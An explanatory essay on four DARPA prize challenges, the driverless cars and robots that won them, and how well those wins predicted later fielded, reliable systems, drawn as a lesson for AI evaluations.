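# From Winning a DARPA Challenge to Fielding a Reliable System, and What It Means for AI Evaluations

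## The four challenges and what their winners had to do

The DARPA challenges were prize contests run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the central research organisation of the US Department of Defense. Teams entered machines that had to complete a hard task within a time limit. This section covers four of the contests. The Grand Challenge was a desert race for driverless vehicles, held in 2004 and again in 2005. The Urban Challenge of 2007 put driverless cars into traffic. In the Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, robots opened doors, turned valves and climbed stairs in a mock disaster zone. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, computers found and repaired software flaws without human help.

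A win in one of these contests showed that a machine could do something difficult on a particular day. Anyone who wants to buy, license or rely on such a machine also needs to know whether it will still do the job next month, in places and weather the organisers did not pick, and without its builders present. How far results from a trial hold outside it is now a practical question in AI. Developers and government institutes test frontier models with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do (including dangerous things), and safety evaluations, which check whether a model or its safeguards avoid harmful behaviour. These are also short trials under conditions the testers choose. The DARPA winners are useful cases because their trials ended at least ten years ago, so there is a record of what happened afterwards.

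### Why DARPA offered prizes

In October 1999, Congress gave the Pentagon the power to pay such prizes, in a section of the United States Code headed *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* (2014). In a report to Congress on the 2005 race, DARPA (2006) gave two main reasons for holding a contest: it would draw in people from outside the existing research community and let officials compare many competing designs directly. The contest was also cheap for the agency, which spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 event, plus the $2 million prize. Teams paid for their own vehicles and could not charge their expenses to a government contract. When it announced the Urban Challenge, DARPA (2006) relaxed this policy by offering selected teams up to $1 million each for development.

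DARPA (2014) recalled ten years after the first race that it had ultimately hoped to see driverless vehicles doing dangerous military work, such as supply convoys. That hope was based on a target from Congress that later accounts have exaggerated. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), an article by members of the team that won the Urban Challenge, described the target as a mandate that a third of US military ground vehicles be unmanned by 2015.

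The law itself is much narrower. In section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the U.S. Congress called the one-third figure "a goal" and counted remotely controlled vehicles towards it. Congress also defined "operational ground combat vehicles" as those the Army acquired through one procurement programme, the Future Combat System, so the goal never covered the whole fleet and did not clearly cover supply trucks. DARPA's one-page sheet for the 2004 race, *Congressional Mandate*, quoted the goal without that definition. Because the goal was tied to one programme, a failure to meet it by 2015 reflects on that programme at least as much as on the vehicles that won in the desert.

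### Rules and results

The figures below come from DARPA's own accounts, except where the text after the table names another source.

| Event | Task | Time limit | Field | Finished | Winner | Winning result | Prize | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | Drive 142 miles of desert | 10 hours | 15 vehicles | 0 | None | Best distance: 7.4 miles | $1m, unclaimed | None; DARPA could stop a vehicle remotely |
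| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | Drive 132 miles of desert | 10 hours | 23 vehicles | 5, of which 4 in time | Stanley (Stanford) | 6 h 53 min | $2m | None; remote stop |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | Drive up to 60 miles in mock city traffic | 6 hours | 11 vehicles | 6 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon and partners) | Just over 4 hours | $2m | None at the wheel; officials could stop and restart vehicles |
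| Robotics Challenge Finals, June 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks | 1 hour | 23 teams | 3 | DRC-Hubo (KAIST, South Korea) | 8 points, in the least time | $2m | Remote operators on a poor link; repairs at a time penalty |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, August 2016 | Find and patch software flaws, and exploit rivals' | Almost 10 hours of play | 7 machines | No finish line | Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | First place | $2m | None |

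Only eight of the 15 vehicles in the 2004 race got past the starting gate, according to AFCEA, a defence-electronics association. Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come* reports that the university's Sandstorm, which went the farthest, misjudged a switchback by six inches and got stuck. In the next race, nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 starters went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

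In 2005 DARPA closed the area around the route for more than two months before the race and gave teams the exact course two hours before the start, so nobody could rehearse it. DARPA also set a speed limit for each stretch. At those speeds the route took about six hours, so Stanley finished within an hour of the practical minimum. A crew with a remote stop switch followed every vehicle. The fifth finisher, a 30,000-pound truck called TerraMax, was still about 50 miles from the finish at sunset. DARPA halted it for the safety of the crew behind it, left it idling overnight in autonomous mode and let it finish the next morning, after the time limit had passed.

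Teams in the Urban Challenge received a map two days before the race and the list of checkpoints five minutes before. DARPA also put thirty cars with safety cages and professional drivers on the roads of a former air force base, and judged the robots on time and on how well they followed California's driving rules. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, but Boss had started more than 20 minutes later, according to Computerworld's *Carnegie Mellon's robocar navigates big win*, and Boss won by about 19 minutes. Urmson and colleagues noted that three of the six finishers, from Cornell, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, needed some human intervention to complete the course. They also gave the distance as 52 miles, while DARPA had announced 60.

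The Robotics Challenge grew out of the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, where people could not safely enter the plant. Remote operators guided the robots, so it did not test full autonomy. DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link and allowed about one hour for all the tasks, down from four in the earlier trials (DARPA, 2014). The tasks included driving a vehicle, cutting a hole in a wall and crossing rubble, with one surprise task each day. A robot that fell had to get up by itself or lose time, New Atlas reported. The penalty for human repairs was ten minutes, according to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015). *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reported that each team kept the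 better of two tries, and that time broke the tie between the three teams with eight points.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help, played Capture the Flag, a hacking game, against one another instead of completing a course. Each had to patch its own flawed programs and find the weaknesses in its opponents' programs before the opponents did. In *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), DARPA quoted the programme's manager, Mike Walker, as saying that its primary goal was "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed cyber defence is possible.

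### What the formats left out

A contest has to leave out a lot to produce a result by evening. It matters which operating conditions it leaves out, meaning the places, inputs, faults and time spans in which a system has to work once people depend on it.

The largest omission from the desert races was other people. The course had no moving obstacles, and the public could not enter the area. DARPA had said that bad weather and nightfall can make off-road driving intractable at useful speeds, yet each race took place on a date fixed in advance, and the one vehicle still moving at dusk in 2005 had to stop. The Urban Challenge added traffic, but it was well behaved. Urmson and colleagues, whose car won, noted that the event had no pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper queues. They also wrote that neither systems engineering nor automated software checking could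 yet validate a vehicle as complex as theirs before deployment.

The Robotics Finals took place at a fairground in front of a grandstand. The bad radio link was a serious attempt at realism, but there was no radiation, and a robot in trouble had its builders within reach, unlike a robot inside a damaged reactor.

Unlike the other contests, the Cyber Grand Challenge included hostile opponents by design. It was still artificial, because the machines worked on custom software in a special testbed, where no customer relied on the programs they patched, and the attackers were other contestants under the same rules.

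Upkeep, cost and long service did not decide any of the five events. At the 2005 qualifying round, teams worked more than 12 hours a day to repair broken components and prepare vehicles for the next run, but this work did not affect the ranking. Although DARPA praised the race format for encouraging cost-effective designs, the prize went to the fastest vehicle regardless of its cost. According to DARPA, TerraMax's night in the desert was the first time a ground vehicle had operated autonomously for more than 24 hours without human intervention, apart from stop and restart commands and five gallons of diesel, though it was parked for much of that time. No one had experience of running such a vehicle daily for months.

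### Capability, reliability and the terms that go with them

A *capability* is something a system can do at least once under given conditions. Stanley's 132-mile drive is a clear example. DARPA told Congress that the 2005 finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds, which seems right as a statement about capability. In the same paragraph of its report, DARPA conceded that building a vehicle able to "operate safely in all environments remains a challenge".

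*Reliability* is how consistently a system does its task over many runs and under the varied conditions of use, without serious failure. The qualifying round for the 2005 race shows the gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably better than the race does, because the vehicles ran the same course repeatedly. Of 43 teams, 23 (more than half) finished at least one of the three runs, but only five (fewer than one in eight) finished all three. Three runs over a 2.5-mile course are still a very mild test of consistency.

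Scoring rules can favour one property over the other. The Robotics Finals counted the better of two tries, so a bad run did not lower a team's score if the other went well. If a robot has a chance *p* of completing the course on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in two is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A robot that succeeds half the time would then record a full score three times in four. Pellerin reported that JunHo Oh, who led the KAIST team, said first prize did not make DRC-Hubo the best robot in the world.

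A *fielded system* is one in regular use by people other than its builders, outside a test. Oshkosh, the company behind TerraMax, transferred technology from the race to an unmanned version of the Army's Palletized Load System, a heavy supply truck, and demonstrated it in Arizona in January 2006. The ordinary truck was a fielded system that had already served in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, but the unmanned version was still a demonstration.

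A failure count means little without *exposure*, the amount of use it covers, such as miles, hours or requests. The distances in DARPA's 2005 results add up to about 1,112 miles, and 18 vehicles dropped out, or roughly one for every 62 miles. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Boss finished the Urban Challenge, so it had no failures if only dropouts count, but its error-recovery software stepped in 17 times over the 52 miles, about once every three miles, according to Urmson and colleagues. The first level of recovery was enough in 14 of these episodes, and an outside observer would generally have noticed nothing. The other three took up more than half of the 11 minutes that Boss spent in recovery. They included needless U-turns that Boss made when its software treated an empty road as blocked, which added two miles to its drive.

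*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome that the test did not measure. DARPA checked this for its own selection process, which many testers do not do. It reported that scores from the teams' videos, site visits and the qualifying round all correlated with performance in the 2005 race, but it did not give coefficients. Predicting race performance from the qualifying round was relatively easy, because the qualifying course copied features of the desert route, including a cattle gate, a steep slope and a tunnel that blocked satellite positioning, and the race took place three days after qualifying ended. Even so, there were misses. A vehicle called Mojavaton completed the qualifying course on the first attempt by any team, but covered only 23 of the 132 miles in the race.

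### Four things a win might predict

People who disagree about whether the challenges "worked" often have different outcomes in mind, at least four of which are worth distinguishing.

1. **The winning machine enters service.** The vehicle, robot or program that won, or a direct production version of it, becomes a fielded system. This is the strictest reading, and the closest to what a buyer or regulator wants from a test, because the thing tested and the thing used are the same.
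2. **Others adopt its techniques.** The machine may go to a museum while its sensors or software methods turn up in products. Rank in the race is not obviously a good guide to this. Among the innovations DARPA picked out after 2005 was a rotating laser sensor from Team DAD, which had come 12th and covered 26 miles.
3. **Its people or company succeed.** Engineers from a winning team may go on to build something quite different that works. Here the win may only have revealed talent that was there already, in which case it is evidence about the team and says little about the dependability of what they entered.
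4. **The whole field matures.** Driverless vehicles, rescue robots or automated software repair become dependable in general, whoever builds them.

DARPA has tended to stress the last of these, which is the hardest to credit to a win and does not even require a winner. *Scientific American*, in a passage that DARPA quoted to Congress, called the 2004 race "a resounding success" for focusing researchers' minds, although no vehicle covered more than about a twentieth of the course. Ten years later, DARPA could point to a growing number of defence and commercial applications, but it admitted that the races' effect on them was not easy to quantify. Measuring it would require knowing how quickly the field would have moved without the races.

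## What became of the Grand Challenge and Urban Challenge winners

Neither Stanley nor Boss went into service or led to a production version. Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology* recounts that Stanley went to the National Museum of American History. But on 8 October 2020, fifteen years to the day after Stanley's win, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo grew out of a Google project that Stanley's former software lead had joined. How well the two wins predicted that service depends partly on what the cars could do and how much DARPA's rules simplified the task.

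### How Stanley crossed the desert

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with its sensors on the roof and six computers in the back, three of which ran the race software. The team treated the race as a software problem because DARPA had told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could cover the course (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006).

Five laser range finders, tilted down at different angles, scanned the ground ahead. The software placed the readings on a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby readings differed too much in height. At first, an error of less than half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt could put an imaginary obstacle in the road, and in one data set the software wrongly flagged 12.6% of the drivable ground. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two readings, so they made the test more lenient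 for readings taken further apart. They then tuned the settings on recordings of a person driving, counting whatever the person drove over as safe. After both changes, the false alarm rate was below 0.1%.

Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team thought the car would need to reach 35 mph. A camera extended the range to about 70 metres. The software sampled the colours of ground that the lasers had just found drivable, then searched for similar colours farther ahead. Because colour can be misleading, the camera controlled only the car's speed, not its steering. Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes to finish and might have lost to Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm.

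Ten times a second, Stanley's planner compared paths that shifted the car left or right of a base line. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left the permitted corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. Other software restarted hung components and slowed the car to 10 mph when satellite positioning failed. The laser data still stalled 17 times, nearly always between miles 22 and 35, and the stalls put phantom obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved noticeably four times and once drove onto the earth bank beside the road, which happened to be drivable. In its slides, the Stanford Racing Team (2011) attributed the trouble to a hard-drive problem.

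DARPA gave Stanley much of the information that a driver normally has to work out. Its route file listed 2,935 points, with a corridor width and a speed limit for each stretch, so Stanley never had to choose a route. On 68% of the course, those limits or cornering limits that the team had computed in advance determined Stanley's speed. When Stanley caught up with a rival, officials paused the rival so that Stanley could pass it as a stationary obstacle. The team also left its radar out of the race, because the software that connected it kept failing and because the team judged from the qualifying round that large obstacles were unlikely on fast stretches. The radar had been very good at detecting abandoned vehicles in tests, so leaving it out suited the race better than it would have suited a supply route. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall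 grass from rocks.

Even with the route supplied, Stanley had little room for error at Beer Bottle Pass, a mountain road and the hardest part of the course. DARPA's corridor did not line up well with the real road, and a bank of earth on the left reached well inside the corridor. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. The team suspected that driving 66 centimetres farther left "would have been fatal in many places", so a car that followed only the satellite coordinates would probably not have finished. That distance is only about twice Stanley's sideways accuracy in testing, which was about 30 centimetres.

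The team's test log is better evidence of reliability than the win. The mean distance between failures that required a human driver to step in rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. The last 418 miles before the qualifying round had no such failure. The team did all of this driving in deserts it had picked to resemble the race course.

### How Boss drove in traffic

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon built with partners including General Motors. Unlike Stanley, it had to predict what other vehicles would do. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Boss kept a list of nearby vehicles using lasers and radars, some of which could swivel to look down side roads. The software represented each vehicle as a rectangle, or as a point if the data were poor, and assumed that vehicles on a road would follow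 its lanes. It used a crude definition of a vehicle, counting anything in a lane or car park that had recently moved, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car.

Boss's planning software had three layers. The top layer chose a route through the road network and changed it if a road was blocked. The middle layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction. It worked out the order from when each car's front bumper entered a small zone at the stop line. To merge from a stop, Boss waited until a large enough gap in traffic had stayed open for one second. The bottom layer generated many possible trajectories and picked the best based on distance from obstacles, smoothness and closeness to the centre of the lane.

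If Boss got stuck, its recovery software set a series of goals, each riskier than the last. On a blocked lane, the car would aim for points 20 to 40 metres ahead, then back up 10 metres, try again and finally attempt a U-turn. If Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, the software picked a random goal nearby. Urmson and colleagues considered this robustness a key part of the win, but it made the system complex and recovery slow. They estimated that human help on three occasions would have saved about 15 minutes.

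As with Stanley, much of Boss's knowledge came from outside the car. The team traced the shapes of the roads by hand from aerial photographs, and Boss corrected its position by comparing painted lane markings with this map. Boss also had software for estimating the shape of an unfamiliar road, but the team left it switched off because photographs of the course suggested it was unnecessary. Without the corrections from the map, Boss would probably have spent a significant amount of time off the road or in the wrong lane. But during qualifying, a lane that the team had drawn incorrectly led Boss to predict that other cars were coming into its path, and it stopped for about 20 seconds before crossing the centre line.

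In the final, Boss misjudged the direction of an oncoming vehicle, swerved and ended up too close to a concrete barrier for its planner to find a safe way out. For about a minute it turned its wheels while barely moving. Then its estimate of its position shifted by about 2 centimetres, which was enough for the planner to find a path.

The team had tested Boss over more than 3,000 kilometres and against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations. Endurance runs uncovered a 2-millimetre gash in a wire that could cut all the car's electrical power. Even so, Urmson and colleagues warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test", meaning to build a car that reliably completes the listed situations but cannot cope with a varied world, so they added unscripted traffic to their tests.

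### The companies that followed

The people who built the winning cars kept working on driverless vehicles after the cars themselves went out of use. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, launched Google's self-driving project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon joined it. Four people who co-wrote the Boss paper later helped found three other companies.

| Company | Start | Link to the races | What followed |
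|---|---|---|---|
| Google's project, later Waymo | 2009 | Thrun (Stanley) and Urmson (Boss) | Driverless rides open to the public since October 2020 |
| Cruise | 2013 | Kyle Vogt had worked on an MIT entry for the 2004 race | General Motors bought it in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Zoox | 2014 | Jesse Levinson came from Stanford's 2007 team, which finished second | Amazon bought it in 2020; public rides in Las Vegas began in September 2025 |
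| Uber's self-driving unit | 2015 | Uber hired dozens of Carnegie Mellon roboticists | Uber agreed to sell it to Aurora in December 2020 |
| Argo AI | 2016 | Bryan Salesky (Boss) | Closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew |
| Nuro | 2016 | Dave Ferguson (Boss) | Turned in 2024 from running its own delivery vehicles to licensing its software |
| Aurora | 2017 | Urmson and Drew Bagnell (Boss) | Began hauling freight in Texas without drivers in spring 2025 |

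Popular accounts tend to simplify this history. *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) credits Carnegie Mellon alumni with helping to start Cruise and Zoox, but Cruise's Vogt came from MIT and Zoox's Levinson from Stanford.

The table does not suggest that a link to a winning team protected a company. Five of the seven ventures had such a link, and two of those five, Argo AI and Uber's unit, closed or changed hands. Of the two without a link, Cruise lost its funding and Zoox now carries passengers. Seven cases are too few to show whether such a link helped or hurt. General Motors helped build Boss and later stopped funding Cruise's taxis.

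### From the wins to a ride without a driver

Waymo has the longest record of these companies. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) describes the project's first assignment: to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The engineers finished the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. The car had to complete each route only once, so this too was a test of capability. The table gives the number of years from each win to the main steps that followed.

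| Milestone | Date | Years after Stanley's win | Years after Boss's win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100-mile route completed | December 2009 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| First passenger alone in a car on public roads | 20 October 2015 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Public taxi service with safety drivers | Late 2018 | About 13 | About 11 |
| Selected riders carried without safety drivers | Summer 2019 | Almost 14 | Almost 12 |
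| Driverless rides open to the public | 8 October 2020 | 15.0 | 12.9 |

The 2015 passenger was Steve Mahan, a blind man who rode through Austin in a small prototype. Waymo (2016) called the trip the world's first fully self-driven car ride. The prototype could reach only 25 mph, according to Waymo (2020), and the public could not book such a trip until five years after Mahan's ride. New Atlas reported that every car in the 2018 service carried a safety driver. From 2019, a few hundred customers rode without one, but they had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Outsiders therefore learned little about how well those rides went.

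The finalists' estimated failure rates help explain the delay. *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) calculates these rates from the share of finalists that completed each course. If serious failures occur at random at an average rate of α per mile, the chance of driving *x* miles without one is e^(−α*x*). Five of 23 vehicles completed the 132-mile course in 2005, which gives α = 0.012. Six of 11 completed the 2007 course, which the paper takes as 60 miles, giving α = 0.010. Both rates are roughly one failure every 100 miles, and McBride and colleagues gave the same rough estimate for their own truck.

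McBride and colleagues presented this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it favors the robots by counting three cars that needed human help in 2007 as successes. If only the three unaided finishers count as successes, the same formula gives one failure every 46 miles. American drivers at the time averaged about 1.1 million miles per injury and 69 million per death. The comparison is loose because a robot that stops in a race has not injured anyone, but they estimated that humans were about four orders of magnitude better at avoiding minor accidents. They correctly concluded from the data that production-level driverless cars would not arrive by the 2015 model year.

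By September 2026, Waymo's service covered 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). State regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, though its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo has clearly fielded a system. Judging how safely it and its competitors drive requires their crash and recall records.

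### Teams that lost and still mattered

Studying only the winners could make winning look more important than it was, because people from losing teams did many of the same things afterwards. Urmson won with Boss in 2007, but he had also been first author of the report on Sandstorm, which failed in 2004, and his university came second in 2005. Anthony Levandowski's 2004 entry, a driverless motorcycle, fell over at the start, but he became an early member of Google's project and later co-founded a self-driving truck company that Uber bought.

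Chance also affected the rankings. Carnegie Mellon's faster car in 2005, H1ghlander, started five minutes ahead of Stanley but lost engine power during the race, and officials eventually paused it at mile 101.5 to let Stanley pass. Sandstorm finished second, 11 minutes behind Stanley, and H1ghlander finished third. Team members didn't find a likely cause until 2017, when someone pressed against a small electronic filter in the engine's wiring and the engine faltered. If the filter was the cause, a fault unrelated to autonomous driving may have determined the winner.

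The most influential hardware came from David Hall's Team DAD, which never finished a race. DARPA had singled out the team's rotating laser after the 2005 race, and Hall's company, Velodyne, developed it into the HDL-64E sensor. Buntz reports that the sensor became the industry standard and cost $75,000 a unit by 2007. Boss carried one when it won the Urban Challenge. Boss's builders thought the sensor came close to what city driving required but was too coarse at long range and too unwieldy for commercial cars. Velodyne later lost its lead, and in 2023 it merged with a rival, Ouster.

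Ford's researchers also did well without winning. The truck they built with Delphi and other partners started fifth in the 2005 final and reached the 2007 final. In 2017 Ford became the main backer of Argo AI, which also had an engineer from a winning team but still closed.

### What happened to the military goal

The Pentagon hoped to have driverless vehicles in the field by 2015, according to InternetNews' *Stanford's Stanley Wins Off-Road Prize* (2005). Congress had tied its target, that a third of the fleet be unmanned by 2015, to the Future Combat System. The Defense Department cancelled that programme in 2009, before it had produced the planned fleet, so the fleet the target applied to did not exist in 2015.

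The vaguer hope of robot supply convoys did not come true on time either. Nearly two decades after Stanley's win, Smithsonian magazine described a DARPA programme called RACER that was still trying to make vehicles drive safely off-road without maps. Its manager, Stuart Young, called it "still a risky business". An Army officer working on commercial self-driving technology told the magazine how many soldiers it could take out of a convoy, but as a possibility rather than routine practice. The military wanted vehicles for unmapped ground with enemies on it, and neither race had tested for that.

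### Did the races create the industry?

Several people close to the races credit them with starting the self-driving car industry. Thrun told Smithsonian magazine that the 2005 race was "truly the birth moment of the modern self-driving car", and Young said Stanley spawned the industry. Both have an obvious interest in this account, since Thrun won the race and Young works for DARPA, which ran it. Thrun also said that earlier efforts had led nowhere, but in 2006 he and his colleagues cited several older systems that had shown "impressive results" in traffic.

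The movement of people is stronger evidence. Google started its project within about 15 months of the Urban Challenge and staffed it from both winning teams. The races had brought these engineers together and let an investor see which of them could make a complete car work by a deadline. It is hard to believe the project would have begun so soon, or with the same staff, without the races.

It can also be argued that money and a decade of engineering, more than the races, produced reliable cars. DARPA spent roughly $10 million on the 2005 race, while Waymo raised about $3 billion from investors in 2020 alone and General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The cars of 2005 and 2007 failed thousands of times too often for public use. Waymo concluded from its first 1,000 miles that demonstrations are fun but the real challenge is "scaling robustly" to millions of safe rides. Yet Argo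 AI and Cruise both had billions of dollars and experienced engineers, and that was not enough. The races probably explain who did the early work and when it began, while the long engineering effort explains why any of it became dependable.

Neither winning machine entered service, so the wins did worst on the strictest of the four meanings of "predict". Their techniques did better. Boss's builders had suggested that cars could locate themselves on a prepared map instead of working out the shape of each road, and Buntz reports that modern driverless cars use maps accurate to 5–10 centimetres. The rotating laser also spread widely, but someone who studied only the 2005 winner would have missed it.

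The wins predicted people's careers better than they predicted anything else, though a strong showing in any of the races seems to have been nearly as good a sign. Driverless taxis became a regular service in some cities about 13 years after Boss won in mock traffic. Driving fast across open country, which Stanley won for, is still a subject of military research.

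## What became of the Robotics Challenge winners, and why their robots failed

None of the three robots that won prizes at the 2015 Robotics Challenge Finals went into regular use for disaster response. KAIST's DRC-Hubo came first. Second place went to Running Man, an Atlas two-legged robot that Boston Dynamics built and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) programmed. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, a four-limbed robot with tracks, came third. The reasons these robots and their rivals failed so often are unusually well documented because members of one team asked the others to explain their mistakes.

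### What the teams reported

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues combined voluntary reports from many of the teams with their own observations of the event and its videos. They belonged to WPI-CMU, a joint Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon team that ran another Atlas. They entered the contest believing that the robots were the main problem, but came to think the operators were. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset, in which people intervened to recover the robot. In their view, no robot moved fast enough to lose control through speed alone; the one-hour limit caused problems by rushing the operators.

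The operators did a lot of the work. Gill Pratt, who organised the contest for DARPA, told MIT Technology Review that the robots were "mostly just puppets". The German team NimbRo, which came fourth, used nine people to control its robot during different tasks. Atkeson and colleagues noted that only operators with months of practice could run the robots. A score in the Finals therefore measured both the robot and its highly trained operators, who had usually built it.

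Small differences between practice and the contest also caused trouble. KAIST reported problems with a drill bit that was slightly longer than the one it had used in practice. A robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had long been stable in its own copy of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Most teams had programmed only one plan for each task because they knew in advance what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect.

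IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU, the three leading Atlas teams, tested extensively in simulation and on real robots in replica courses, but all still had bugs that caused falls or poor performance. Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulation or formal proofs of correctness would have made much difference, because both rely on models that leave out things like dust, oil leaks, heat and worn joints. They wondered whether robots could be made reliable only through vastly more testing in varied real places, as is done with cars, and called such testing hugely expensive.

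The hardware was worse, with WPI-CMU's Atlas running for hours, or at most days, between failures. The team could not repair the robot itself, so it often practised with parts broken. The robot's two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, yet the team planned to pick up and turn the drill with both hands. Using two hands was more dependable than using one when both arms worked, but Atkeson and colleagues later called the plan a big mistake. IHMC used one hand and completed the drill task on both days.

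### What self-reports cannot show

Because the reports were voluntary, they do not cover failures at teams that did not answer. The study also does not report how many commands the operators sent or how often lower-ranked teams made similar mistakes, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from "the top six all had major operator errors" or tell whether errors separated good teams from bad ones.

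It is also hard to assign one cause to a fall. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) describes two falls on the first day. In the first, the Atlas robot stepped down from a cinder block without the special posture the step required. The report classes this as operator error, but Atlas needed the posture only because its ankles could not bend far enough. The report first attributes the second fall, on the stairs, to a combination of haste, a programming bug and wobbling that the earlier fall may have caused, but a few pages later attributes it to a software mistake.

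Teams that used the same model of robot also disagreed about it. IHMC called Atlas "extremely robust and repeatable", but it was describing the 2013 trials, before Atlas received its electric forearms, so this does not flatly contradict WPI-CMU's experience. But IHMC also wrote that its robot had a bad right knee at the time, which gave way during the valve task.

Atkeson and colleagues also had a stake in the findings. They did the study partly because they disagreed with CHIMP's team about why CHIMP had been less consistent than the robot from their own team, WPI-CMU. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) does not list WPI-CMU among the top six, so the study's main finding, about operators, concerns other teams. Still, the researchers devoted much of the study to WPI-CMU's own mistakes, and they did not find support for the claim that CHIMP fell because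 it moved too fast.

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) provides a partial check by outside observers, who watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course. They recorded attempts, times and critical incidents, and compared these with how each team controlled its robot. Teams performed better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined sensor data in several ways. This supports the emphasis on operators, but it is a correlation across 20 teams, and those with good control systems may have done better partly because they were better prepared in general.

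### CHIMP and the slower robot

CHIMP weighed 443 pounds and could stand still without balancing, so its designers did not expect it to fall. WPI-CMU's Atlas stood on two legs and had to balance constantly. In the competition, however, CHIMP fell and WPI-CMU's Atlas did not.

| | CHIMP | WPI-CMU's Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' aim | The fastest possible time | Points, without rushing |
| First day | All 8 tasks in 55 min 15 s, with a fall | 7 tasks, about 30 seconds inside the hour |
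| Second day | Hit a barricade with the car; ran out of time | 7 tasks |
| Result | Third place and $500,000 | No prize |

On its first run, CHIMP caught a limb on the car as it climbed out, then fell sideways in the doorway, where the floor sloped by two or three degrees. IEEE Spectrum reported that its automatic routine for getting up could not work because the robot was lying against the doorframe. The operators moved its limbs remotely until it flopped onto its belly, and the routine then stood it up. CHIMP later slid back down the stairs twice before reaching the top. *Developing a Robust Disaster Response Robot*, by Haynes, Stager and Stentz, reports that CHIMP was the only robot in the contest to stand up again after a fall.

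WPI-CMU tried to avoid falling in the first place. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *No Falls, No Resets*, explain that their Atlas took one step every four seconds, although it could walk reliably at five times that rate. The slow pace let operators stop it at any point. The team also wrote software to predict falls. It calculated a "capture point", roughly the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest, and corrected it for outside forces:

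corrected capture point = *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + Δ

Here *c* is the robot's centre of mass projected onto the ground, *v* and *z* are the centre of mass's horizontal velocity and height, and *g* is gravitational acceleration. Δ is an estimated correction for outside forces on the robot and for errors in the software's model of its mass. If the computed point left a safe area under and between the robot's feet while the robot was using its hands, the software froze the robot in place, still balancing, so that an operator could take over.

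On the second day, the right forearm failed just as the robot began to cut the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot before it fell. The robot lost the point for the wall, but the operator recovered it and it went on to the next task.

CHIMP benefited because only the better of a team's two runs counted. Adding the two days together would still not have put WPI-CMU first, because KAIST and IHMC each completed seven tasks on the first day and eight on the second, for a total of 15 against WPI-CMU's 14. WPI-CMU stood out because nobody had to touch its robot, but the rules penalized a rescue only with lost time. IHMC earned part of its first-day score after people had lifted its robot back up.

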